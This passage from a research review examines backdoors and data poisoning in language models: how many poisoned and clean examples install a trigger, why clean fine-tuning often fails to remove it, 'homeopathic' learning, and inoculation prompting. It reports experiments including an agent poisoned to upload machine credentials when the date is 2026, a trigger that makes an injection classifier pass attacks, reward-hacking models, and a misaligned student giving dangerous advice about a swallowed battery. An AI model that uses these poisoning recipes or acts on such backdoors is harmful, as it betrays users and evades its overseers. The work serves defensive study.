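Luong and Chen tested this on text classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, with a rare word or a whole sentence as the trigger. Each backdoor had a success rate above 95% before clean training. The table gives the range of success rates afterwards, across the three models and both triggers.

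| Clean task | After low-rank fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 87.1% to 100% | 9.4% to 77.6% |
| Product-review sentiment (CR) | 84.2% to 100% | 20.3% to 99.6% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 99.8% to 100% | 98.3% to 100% |

Full fine-tuning helped remove the backdoors on the two sentiment tasks, though unevenly. It hardly helped on the grammar task, so training every weight does not guarantee removal.

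In one LLaMA model with low-rank updates, enlarging the finished update barely changed the backdoor's success rate until a certain scale, past which the rate dropped sharply, as the formula predicts. A scale of 128 also reduced accuracy on ordinary sentences. Luong and Chen suggest that the updates are weak partly because the poisoned models already perform the clean task well. Their BERT model scored 86% on product reviews before any clean training, so clean training had little to correct. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) similarly reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean loss alone stayed in the region where backdoor loss is low, and that moving the weights further from their starting point helped.

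### Survival and simplicity

A trigger condition's persistence through clean training doesn't show that it uses few weights. The hand-built sixteen-weight neuron that detects a white square has a total below zero on an ordinary picture, so it outputs zero, and it still outputs zero after a small change to its weights. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and clean training leaves the neuron unchanged. The same would be true of a detector with a million weights. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gives this explanation for backdoors in image classifiers, and *BAN* (2024) also says clean fine-tuning fails because clean data doesn't activate the backdoor.

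Weight decay, a common setting that reduces every weight by a small fraction at each update, could still shrink an unused detector. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining, it would have shrunk a weight that received no other updates to about 0.2% of its original size over the whole run, but poisoned documents kept renewing the detector. They set weight decay to zero for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and in reinforcement learning it could have shrunk a weight by less than 0.1%. Weight decay during post-training therefore did almost nothing to shrink a detector, whatever its size.

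A condition that needs few parameters or bits can also disappear quickly. In a language model, the weights that detect a trigger are also used for other tasks, and clean training can disturb them while improving performance on those tasks. In Zhan and colleagues' models, gradient compatibilities were negative, and clean updates weakened the backdoor although the clean data never contained the trigger. How fast that happens depends on how much the clean task and the backdoor interfere, which is separate from the number of parameters or bits the condition needs.

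Zhan and colleagues' experiments also produced two versions of the 7-billion model that issued the malicious command almost regardless of the trigger, on 99% and 87% of untriggered prompts. Both lost the behaviour entirely within the first pass through the clean data, whereas the ordinary backdoor kept a success rate of 20% after all 3,000 updates. Poor gradient compatibility doesn't obviously explain this, because the 99% version had a slightly better value than the ordinary backdoor (−0.058 against −0.079), though its initial strength was lower. Issuing the command on every prompt is the simpler policy because it needs no trigger detector, but nearly every clean example contradicted it, so clean training pushed the model away from it.

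## The untriggered examples that keep a behaviour tied to its trigger

Poisoned examples contain both the trigger and the behaviour, so a model that always shows the behaviour fits them as well as a model that shows it only when the trigger is present. Only clean examples favour the second model, and the number of them needed to teach a condition is therefore part of that condition's complexity. Pallakonda and colleagues measured this in 161 fine-tuning runs, varying the poisoned and clean examples separately.

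### Varying both kinds of example

Most poisoning experiments can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because both rise together whether the poisoned examples replace clean ones or are added to a fixed clean set. Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned examples fixed while the data grew a hundredfold. But their poisoned examples never outnumbered the clean ones, and in the main fine-tuning runs each poisoned example had its own untriggered counterpart. Those runs couldn't show what happens when clean examples are scarce.

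Pallakonda and colleagues started from software-engineering conversations, written by language models, in which an agent runs shell commands. They made two versions of each. The clean version gives a system date in 2018, 2020 or 2022 to 2025 and leaves the commands unchanged. The poisoned version gives a date in 2026 and adds a command that uploads the machine's credentials to the attacker. The requests are otherwise identical, so only the year predicts the added command.

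The number of poisoned examples, N, ranged from 25 to 3,181, and the number of clean ones, B, took six values from 795 to 3,181. The experimenters ran each combination with four random seeds in the region where outcomes were changing. Each run trained a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-4B for two passes through its data. The tests used 1,000 held-out requests of each kind and greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token.

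Of the 161 runs, 63 installed the backdoor. All 63 had at least 750 poisoned examples, and installation became common from about 1,000. The share of examples that were poisoned predicted installation much less well. The backdoor was installed in 22 of the 48 runs with a share between 25% and 35%, but in only 6 of the 17 with a share between 35% and 45%.

Whether an installed backdoor kept to its trigger depended on the clean examples. The experimenters counted a backdoor as conditional if its false trigger rate was at most 2%. When N was no larger than B, 31 of 36 installed backdoors met this standard. When N was larger, only 7 of 27 did. The same 63 models, sorted by the number of clean examples alone, look like this:

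| Clean examples (B) | Installed backdoors | Conditional | Median false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The random seed had a large effect near the boundary between the backdoor installing and failing to install. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples ended with training losses of 0.2743, 0.2763, 0.2767 and 0.2809, and attack success rates of 99.7%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 23.1% respectively.

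The loss may have been a poor warning sign because it is an average over every token the agent writes, and the choice to add the command may depend on a single token. Suppose a conversation has 300 such tokens, and one model gives the command a probability of 0.99 after the trigger while another gives it 0.4. The second model's loss is about 0.9 higher on that token, but averaged over all the tokens, including those in clean conversations, the difference is only about 0.0014. With greedy decoding, the first model would add the command every time after the trigger, while the second would never add it if it gave the alternative a probability of 0.6.

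Because outcomes vary this much, four seeds give a poor estimate of any one combination's installation rate. Pallakonda and colleagues note that two successes in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

### A ratio or a number

They conclude that the backdoor stays tied to its trigger only while the poisoned examples don't outnumber the clean ones. A simpler rule, a fixed minimum number of clean examples, fits the table better. Of the 35 installed backdoors with at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 were conditional, and of the 28 with fewer, only 4 were. This rule misclassifies 5 of the 63 models, whereas the one-for-one rule misclassifies 12. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results favours the simpler rule, but the neighbouring cut-offs of 1,591 and 2,386 also make fewer errors than the one-for-one rule, with 6 and 10.

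Support for the one-for-one rule also depends heavily on the last row of the table, where N could not exceed B and all 23 backdoors were conditional. Without that row, the comparison is 8 of 13 against 7 of 27. Under the exact test that Pallakonda and colleagues used, chance would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, compared with about two in a million for the full data.

Training length complicates both rules. Every run made two passes through its data, so a run with 1,000 poisoned examples made about 110 weight updates when B was 795 and about 260 when B was 3,181. Some of the improvement with more clean data may come from longer training.

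Greedy decoding gives another reason to expect a boundary near N = B. A model that ignores the date fits the data best by giving the command a probability of N/(N + B). With 1,500 poisoned and 795 clean examples, that is 65%, so greedy decoding produces the command on every request, and the run counts as installed with a false trigger rate near 100%. With 1,500 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples, the probability is 32%, and the model never issues the command. A model can therefore count as installed without learning to use the date only if most of its training examples are poisoned. The median rates of 94% and 86% in the first two rows are about what models that mostly ignore the date would produce.

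By the same reasoning, the 750 threshold is a minimum for learning the conditional policy. The smallest clean set had 795 examples, so clean examples were in the majority in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned ones. The agent could not learn the backdoor in any of those runs without learning the date. The grid did not test how few examples would teach the agent to issue the command every time. That number could be much lower, and the difference would be part of the extra examples the condition requires.

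Within the grid, a reliable backdoor that kept to its trigger took about 1,000 poisoned examples. It also took clean examples, either one for each poisoned example or roughly 1,600 to 2,400 in total, depending on which rule is right. An unconditional policy needs no clean examples. Many attackers can get them easily, because an ordinary training set consists of them.

Even the behaviour most tightly tied to its trigger sometimes appears without it. The four-billion-parameter agent, trained on 3,181 triggered and 3,181 clean examples, had a false trigger rate of 0.3% under greedy decoding. When the experimenters sampled its outputs at a temperature of 2.0, which makes improbable tokens much more likely, the rate rose to 2.96%. An agent trained only on the clean examples never issued the command at any temperature.

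### Counterexamples for a trigger made of two parts

The clean conversations in the date experiment are near misses, since each has a date where the trigger would be. Ordinary clean data may contain nothing like the trigger, and a model trained on even a large amount of it can learn too loose a condition. Huang and colleagues showed this with a trigger that was supposed to work only with "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 16,000 clean messages and 1,600 poisoned ones, and the model answered "joy" to 99.96% of messages when only "frankly" was present. With 160 poisoned messages, the figure was still 99.72%.

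In the training examples, "frankly" alone predicted the answer "joy", so the model had learned to give that answer without using the second word or either word's position. To correct this, the experimenters added "negative examples", which contain part of the trigger, or all of it in the wrong places, and keep their correct answers. In one version they added two kinds, each with one trigger word in its proper place. In the final version they added five kinds, with 1,600 examples of each. The table gives false trigger rates for 1,600 poisoned examples. An unpoisoned model wrongly answered "joy" on 2% to 3% of the same tests.

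| Words in the test prompt | No negative examples | Two kinds | Five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" in the instruction | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| "frankly" in the message | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| "frankly" in the instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
| both in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| both in the message | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| both, but swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |

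The attack success rate was at least 99.9% in all three versions, so the negative examples tightened the condition here without weakening the behaviour. The two kinds of negative example trained the model not to show the behaviour when only one word was present. They only partly trained it to depend on the words' positions, because no training example had both words in the same place.

This more exact condition took 8,000 negative examples, or five for each poisoned one. Using fewer may not be enough. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the experimenters trained on 480 poisoned messages, halving the number of negative examples raised the false trigger rate for "instantly" alone from 3.44% to 35.11%. Using more than one negative example of each kind per poisoned example brought little further improvement. The experimenters also found that negative examples can slightly lower the attack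 success rate, so an attacker who adds too many may make the backdoor more precise but less reliable.

It is less clear how many kinds of negative example are needed as the number of words in the trigger grows. If a trigger has n words and each belongs in one place, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some of them but not all. That is 2 for two words, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. A model probably doesn't need to see every combination. Suppose a detector adds up evidence from the words, like the neuron that responds to two patches out of three. If it doesn't fire whichever single word is missing, it won't fire when several are missing either, so n kinds of negative example, each missing one word, would be enough. The results above support this, since the two kinds of single-word example also removed nearly all false triggers from swapped words, which the model had never seen in training.

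### How adapter backdoors spread to similar inputs

Even when a trigger has only one part, a model can learn to respond to just some of the phrase. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested which part. The task was to label user prompts as benign or as injections, which are prompts that try to override a model's instructions. Each poisoned example put the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" before an injection and labelled it "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle added these examples to a fixed set of 546 clean ones and trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

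Attack success rose from about 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24, averaged over three seeds. Between those counts, runs with the same number of poisoned examples differed widely. Lelle then tested which other phrases, used in place of the trigger, still made an adapter label injections as benign. Each Qwen column below shows one adapter, trained on 15, 25 or 50 poisoned examples. The Llama column shows two Llama 3.2 1B adapters, each trained on 25. A third Llama adapter learned the trigger poorly, with a success rate of 30%.

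| Phrase before the injection | Qwen, 15 | Qwen, 25 | Qwen, 50 | Llama, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% | 97%, 90% |
| Another RFC with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% | 26%, 21% |
| Another technical standard with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% | 48%, 43% |
| A legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 3% | 5% | 48%, 45% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% | 3% | 3% | 22%, 19% |

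The Qwen adapters had learned to respond to almost any RFC, and the section number hardly mattered. The Llama adapters responded to the first word instead. On prompts that began with a lower-case "per", they labelled 96% and 89% of injections as benign, compared with 10% and 6% for phrases that began with something else. Even a phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked 90% and 85% of the time. The two models learned different triggers from the same poisoned examples, and neither was the one the attacker had written.

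Clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by more than ten to one in all of these runs. But few if any of the clean examples could have contained an RFC number, so nothing in the data distinguished RFC 8472 from RFC 9110. In the Qwen adapters, other RFCs worked about half as well as the trigger with 20 poisoned examples and nearly as well with 25. But in the two-part experiments on GPT-J, the false trigger rate for "instantly" alone fell from 32.94% with 160 poisoned examples to 3.44% with 480, because Huang and colleagues increased the negative examples along with the poisoned ones.

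Not every trigger spreads this way. When Lelle used "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the adapters responded to variations in its verb and ending but to none of the other kinds of phrase, and average success was lower, at 79%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of two larger models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trigger words other than the trained one also set off the behaviour, and the trigger's position hardly mattered.

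### One for one in other experiments

Studies often use equal numbers of triggered and untriggered examples, but this is usually a design choice. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a backdoor trained on 400 harmful instructions with the trigger, which the model should obey, and 400 without it, which the model should refuse. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) ties an "evil" persona to a trigger by pairing triggered questions with untriggered copies that have harmless answers. These designs work, but they don't show that fewer untriggered examples would fail.

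The threshold of 750 poisoned examples doesn't carry over to other tasks either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses input length as the trigger, reached an average success rate of 91.43% with 90 poisoned examples.

The best evidence against a one-for-one rule comes from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers training data in which most answers show a wanted trait together with an unwanted one, such as writing in French but entirely in capitals. A common remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The instruction acts much like a trigger, but the unwanted trait often appears without it.

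To prevent this, the experimenters took a clean subset, 5% of the data, whose answers showed only the wanted trait. They repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training data, and paired it with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. This reduced the unwanted trait on such prompts in all six combinations of model and trait, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Using distinct clean examples for 25% or 50% of the data gave a reduction of about the same size.

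Two differences limit the comparison with the date experiment. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report an average score for the trait instead of using a 2% standard, and that score remained higher than after training on clean data alone. Their trigger also describes the behaviour, so a model that already writes in capitals when asked has less to learn than one that must connect a year with a command.

Both the number and the variety of the clean prompts mattered. Using one standard assistant prompt for all the clean examples reduced the unwanted trait on average, and using varied prompts reduced it further. For one trait, a poetic style, the single prompt did worse than giving the instruction with every example.

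The experimenters also narrowed the condition by adding counterexamples close to the trigger. In this version, the instruction said that the unwanted trait should appear only with a certain password. Some clean examples included the instruction without a password, and others included it with a wrong one. The experimenters then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the correct one. All twelve produced much less of the unwanted trait than the correct password did.

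## Clean examples that make a backdoor appear

In the experiments with dates and trigger words, clean examples narrowed a behaviour that the model would have learned without them. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a model hardly learns the behaviour unless the training data mixes clean examples with the poisoned ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the false homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

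### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait, provided both models started from the same weights. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had a user named Michael give it lists of numbers to continue. They kept only replies that were plain lists of 5 to 10 whole numbers, and removed any list containing a number with a strong cultural meaning, such as 88 or 666. This gave them 5,000 poisoned examples that contained no German. The clean examples came from the same model without the German instruction, continuing similar lists for users with other names or no name.

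They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, the students, and asked them everyday questions, such as what their favourite colour was. Adding 100,000 clean lists raised the share of German answers to Michael from 0% to 72.0%, and the students answered nobody else in German. In a similar test with Gemma-3-4b-it, the share rose from 0% to 98.7%.

Clarke and colleagues also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The students never answered in German when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison. A second, independent set of runs averaged 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. The rate rose and fell in both sets, and again with teachers that answered in Spanish and French.

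One student trained on five such conditions at once, each pairing a name with a language. It learned all five when the names suited the languages, such as Wilhelm for German and Pierre for French, although its Swahili was repetitive. With Kevin, Brian, Nancy, Gary and Susan as the names, it learned only German and French. A trigger that the model already associates with the behaviour seems to need less training than an arbitrary one.

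### Bird names, grading scripts and digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual training method, so the experimenters tested whether the same effect occurs without it. The table compares each model trained only on poisoned examples with one trained on both poisoned and clean examples.

| Behaviour | Poisoned alone, with trigger | Clean examples added, with trigger | Clean examples added, without trigger |
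|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 labelled as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The persona comes from earlier work, in which GPT-4.1 started to answer like someone from the 19th century after fine-tuning on obsolete bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America*. Clarke and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 600 requests from Michael to name a bird, each answered with an obsolete name. The 20,000 clean examples were the same requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the book that are still in use. The 71.9% is probably too high, because a language model judged the answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers from the Gemma version that the judge had accepted, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona, and most of the others contained archaic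 fragments. These fragments also appeared only for Michael, so the behaviour does seem to depend on the name.

The misaligned answers come from training on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a grading rule but misses the point of the task. In one example, the grader rewards a high proportion of technical terms, and the model's "definition" is just a list of them. Each poisoned example included an inoculation prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples had an ordinary assistant prompt and answers the model had given to other tasks before this training.

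Every training set had 970 examples. Students trained on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples misbehaved more under the inoculation prompt than students trained only on poisoned ones. One told a user not to call anyone about a child who might have swallowed a button battery. A developer who tested the poisoned examples by training on them alone would have seen a misbehaviour rate of 6.7%, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. Each run's rate is the highest from five checkpoints, which inflates it slightly, since students trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by the same method.

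The digit experiment trained a network on patched 0s to 4s labelled 7, then tested it on patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which never appeared with that patch in training. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched 0s to 4s to the training data made the network far more likely to label the test digits 7. Every run had the same number of weight updates, so the network saw each poisoned picture about 8 times with the clean data and about 38 times without it. Without the clean data, the network also labelled most unpatched 0s to 4s as 7. The clean pictures therefore made its response to 0s to 4s depend more on the patch, while also extending the patch's effect to other digits.

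### Testing other explanations

In the language experiments, adding clean data also added training steps. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, and it gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists for nearly as many steps produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time, about equally often for Michael and for names the student had never seen. They ran these checks only at the largest mixture, but the number of steps was fixed in every reward-hacking and digit run, so it did not grow with the clean data.

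Removing the names from all examples eliminated the German answers in nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. The student must be able to distinguish poisoned prompts from clean ones.

The clean examples also have to resemble the poisoned ones. When the experimenters replaced all the clean lists with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the German rate was 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the Alpaca answers. With the birds, clean answers that gave the modern names of the same species worked best, producing a persona rate of 60.1% in Qwen3-8B, against about 40% when the clean answers named other birds. General instruction data had no effect. Resemblance mattered less for reward hacking, where the rate of misaligned answers was 9.7% when Alpaca served as the clean data and 6.0% when school maths problems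 did.

The backdoor also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists and began to answer in German at about 500. That minimum depends on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 never produced the backdoor, while batches of 256 gave peak rates of 24%, 2% and 24% in three runs. The student seems to need roughly one poisoned example per batch. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors formed with a far smaller proportion of poisoned data, presumably because each of their poisoned documents showed the behaviour openly, whereas these lists contain only a faint trace of it.

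The optimiser, or training algorithm, also matters. Training with stochastic gradient descent never produced the German behaviour. On the bird data it produced a weak persona that didn't depend on the name, appearing at a rate of 8.8% for Michael and 10.1% for everyone else. With AdamW, the rate was between 16.0% and 80.5% for Michael and at most 5.0% for everyone else. AdamW scales each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, which could help the model learn a weak feature such as a name, but these runs don't test that explanation.

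Gemma-3-4b-it also learned to answer Michael in German when training changed all its weights instead of an adapter. Six of the nine full-weight runs then lost the behaviour during further training on the same data, while all nine adapter runs kept it. The two groups used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the adapter.

### A regression with two features

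Clarke and colleagues offer a small statistical model of the effect. It is a ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. Each training example i has a score yᵢ, the amount of the trait in its response relative to the original model. Two features predict the score, uᵢ for the task (here, continuing a list of numbers) and vᵢ for the trigger:

yᵢ = β_task uᵢ + β_trig vᵢ + noise

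On a poisoned example, uᵢ = φ and vᵢ = s, where φ and s are the strengths of the task and trigger features in the network. On a clean example, uᵢ = φ√q and vᵢ = 0, where q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The n_p poisoned examples have an average score of θ, and the n_c clean examples have an average score of 0. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λ(β_task² + β_trig²) over β_task and β_trig. The penalty keeps the student close to the original model.

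It helps to work with each feature's contribution to the score of a poisoned example, b_task = φβ_task and b_trig = sβ_trig. The penalty is then a·b_task² + c·b_trig², with

a = λ/φ² and c = λ/s².

A network presumably represents the whole form of a request and its reply much more strongly than it represents one name. If so, φ is much larger than s, and a is much smaller than c. A stronger feature needs a smaller coefficient to change the answer by the same amount, so its penalty is smaller.

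For a clean example the predicted score is √q·b_task and the correct score is 0, which adds q·b_task² to the squared error. Leaving out noise, which doesn't affect the average result, training minimises

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q n_c)b_task² + c·b_trig².

The constants a and c thus act like extra clean examples, a of them containing only the task and c of them only the trigger. Let r = θ − b_task − b_trig be the part of the trait that the fit misses. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each contribution is zero, so

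b_task = n_p r/(a + q n_c) and b_trig = n_p r/c.

The second equation gives r = (c/n_p)b_trig. Dividing the first by the second gives b_task = [c/(a + q n_c)]b_trig. Since θ = b_trig + r + b_task,

θ = b_trig[1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)].

Let L = b_trig/θ be the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger. Then

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so L is also the fraction of the trait that the student shows him in conversation.

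Clarke and colleagues choose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, which makes the task feature about 5.5 times as strong as the trigger. With n_p = 5,000, c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean examples, the last term is c/a = 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03, and the task's share of the trait is 0.96. With 100,000 matching clean examples (q = 1), the last term falls to 1,500/100,050, or 0.015, so L = 1/1.315, or about 0.76, and the task's share falls to 0.01. The other 0.23 is never learned, because the penalty on the trigger's coefficient still applies.

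### What the condition costs in this model

The poisoned lists fit equally well whether the model links the trait to the number task or to Michael, but the penalty for the same contribution is 30 times as large for Michael, so the model learns to link it to the task. The resulting policy is unconditional among requests to continue a list, since it ignores who is asking. Clean lists contradict this policy, and with enough of them, using the trigger gives a lower total loss, including the penalty.

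We can therefore use the model to estimate how many contrasting clean examples a network needs to learn the condition. With the illustrative constants, L reaches half its maximum at about 1,100 clean examples that match the poisoned task exactly. If q is 0.01, it takes about 110,000.

The unconditional rule shows up only on test inputs that resemble the training task. A student model that has linked German to number lists still chats in English. But the digit classifier trained without clean 0s to 4s labelled too many unpatched test pictures as 7, because those pictures belong to the same task as the poisoned ones.

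Measurements inside two German-number students partly support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved each student's residual stream towards German. They defined that direction as the change that a German instruction produces in the original model, which has a length of 736. In a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the movement was 100 for prompts with Michael's name and 51 for prompts with other names. In a student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, it was 600 for Michael and roughly 30 for the others. Training on poison alone did produce a small shift towards German on prompts without the trigger, but the regression predicts no shift there because it assumes that ordinary questions contain none of the task feature. Either the questions share something with the task or the feature is less cleanly separated than the regression assumes.

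The formula also limits L to 1/(1 + c/n_p), however many clean examples there are, so too few poisoned examples can never produce the full behaviour. The next table compares L, calculated with the same constants and 100,000 clean examples, with the German rates that Clarke and colleagues measured at the end of training.

| Poisoned lists | L in the model | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
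| 400 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.30 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 72.0% |

The two columns rise together, but the real students have a threshold that the formula lacks. This is consistent with the model, which requires only that the rate increase with L.

The formula is harder to fit to the fixed-size experiments. For a large training set, the best poisoned share under the formula is √q/(1 + √q), which is never more than a half. The German peak at 30% would then imply a q of about 0.18. The bird-name rates in Gemma-3-4b-it were highest at 8% and 15% poison, which requires a q of about 0.03 or less. That is surprisingly low for clean examples with the same requests and the same kind of answer.

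### Results outside the model

The model's most serious gap concerns large amounts of poison. Without clean data, it limits L to about a/(a + c), or 0.03, however many poisoned examples there are. Yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned the behaviour from poisoned lists alone when there were enough of them. Its highest rate of answering Michael in German averaged 6.0% with 30,000 lists, 26.0% with 50,000, 76.0% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. It never answered anyone else in German, although its training data contained no other names. By comparison, a single run with 2,500 poisoned and 97,500 clean lists reached 92.0%. Contrasting examples are therefore a very efficient way to teach the condition, but not the only one.

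The result also depends on whether the teacher sees Michael's name while it writes the poisoned lists, as it did in most of the experiments. When the experimenters added the name afterwards, 30,000 poisoned lists taught Qwen3-8B to answer Michael in German 28.0% to 70.0% of the time with no clean data. The regression has no term for this difference.

The formula also wrongly predicts that adding both poisoned and clean examples always strengthens the backdoor. In an experiment with a teacher trained to misbehave only for Michael, 4,743 poisoned lists and 95,257 clean ones passed on misconduct at a rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave a rate of 26%. Clean data can also simply dilute the poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the peak rates were 10% and 24% in the two runs with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% with 200,000, when most batches contained no poisoned list. The formula doesn't account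 for batches, the optimiser or the backdoors that vanished when all the weights were trained.

Clarke and colleagues did not find this effect with risky financial advice, which makes a model misbehave without any clean data. The language models they used were all small, and they didn't test pretraining.

### Clean answers placed under the trigger

In all these experiments the clean examples lack the trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues (September 2026) instead trained on clean answers to prompts that contained the trigger, which weakened the behaviour. Their trigger was an inoculation prompt, and their training data already included clean answers under other prompts. They replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the unwanted answers under the inoculation prompt with clean versions of the same answers, keeping the training set the same size.

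Backdoor dilution replaces some of the unwanted answers in the training data with clean ones. Averaged over six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted trait under the inoculation prompt fell roughly in line with the share of unwanted answers that remained. Much of the trait was still present when half of those answers had been replaced. Its level under prompts that didn't ask for it hardly changed.

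The regression gives the same straight line. If a share x of the triggered examples have a score of 0, their average score falls from θ to (1 − x)θ. The trigger's contribution is L times that average, and L doesn't depend on θ, so the behaviour is multiplied by 1 − x. Clean examples without the trigger change L, because they make the task a worse explanation of the scores. We therefore can't predict from the number of clean examples whether the backdoor will get stronger or weaker, unless we also know how many of them contain the trigger.

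Mistakes in sorting the data have equally lopsided effects. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 5% of the clean answers under ordinary prompts with unwanted ones (about 60 of 5,000 training examples), the score for the unwanted trait under such prompts rose from 22.4 to 29.7 on a 100-point scale. Replacing 50% raised it to 58.9. Clean answers misplaced under the inoculation prompt left the score between 20.1 and 21.7, even when they made up half of the examples there.

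### When the inoculation prompt becomes the trigger

Inoculation prompts, which developers use to keep a behaviour from spreading, can work well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without the instruction, often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In the regression's terms, the score that training has to explain is small because the original model already speaks Spanish when told to.

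Inoculation prompting can also weaken a backdoor. Researchers trained a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code with a trigger string and 6,000 pieces of secure code without it. This training normally makes the model misbehave in many ways when the string is present. An inoculation prompt that described the assistant as evil only when an unusual token appeared greatly reduced the trigger's effect, even though it didn't name the token. A prompt that called the assistant evil without mentioning a condition reduced the effect much less.

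But an inoculation prompt also marks the bad examples, and a model can learn to depend on it. Dubiński and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the test questions also included. Models fine-tuned without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Ten models were trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system message, four of them never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%.

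Other wordings also set off the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the random seed, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could do it. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, left a much narrower trigger, with only close paraphrases of the prompt bringing the persona back. In a separate test on insecure code, GPT-4.1 models trained under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers when the system message only asked for honesty, though that message had no such effect on the original model.

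Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs narrowed the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for false answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, 11.6% of its replies to general questions were misaligned under that exact prompt, and none were misaligned under a similar or opposite prompt. When another model had written the answers, 21.6% of replies were misaligned under the exact prompt.

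*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains which wordings work. Prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce activity inside the model closer to what the inoculation prompt produces, and this similarity predicts how much behaviour a prompt brings back better than similarity of wording does. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained a specially learned token, and negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still elicited misconduct. The effect's strength again varied widely between seeds.

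Varying the inoculation prompt during training doesn't confine misalignment to the prompt any better. When Clarke and colleagues trained on risky financial advice without clean data, adding fifteen paraphrases of the original prompt raised the misalignment rate when the prompt was absent from 11.3% to 24.2%.

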